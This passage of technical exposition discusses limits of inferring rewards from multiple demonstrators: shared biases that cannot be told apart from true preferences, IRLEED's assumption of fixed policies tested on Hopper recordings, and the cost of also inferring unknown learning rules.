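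Suppose three people with β = 1 act as though an apple were worth 1, 2 and 3 units more than a banana. If the penalty is the sum of the squared biases, the observer will infer a difference of 2 units. This is correct if the biases cancel out, as they tended to on the grid because Beliaev and Pedarsani drew them from a distribution centred on zero. If the three people overvalue apples by 1 unit on average, the true difference is 1 unit, but the recordings are the same. Adding demonstrators helps with biases that differ between people but not with biases they share.

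IRLEED also assumes that each demonstrator's policy stays fixed, so it doesn't model learning. One test used data that resembled stages of learning, combining one recording each from a barely trained, a partly trained and an expert policy for the one-legged robot Hopper. IRLEED performed better on this mixture than the method it extends, but not as well as training on the expert's recording alone. Although IRLEED can give unskilled behaviour less weight, it cannot use the experiences that led from one policy to the next.

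An observer that doesn't know the learning rule could still use those experiences by treating the rule as another unknown, which Giles and Chan suggest as future work. It would simulate a learner for every combination of reward function and learning rule. With 25 reward functions, 11 values of λ and 5 of β, that makes 1,375 learners instead of 25. If the learner's starting estimates were also unknown, the observer could not tell some combinations apart however long it watched, as with the browser and the folk lover with high expectations in the music app.
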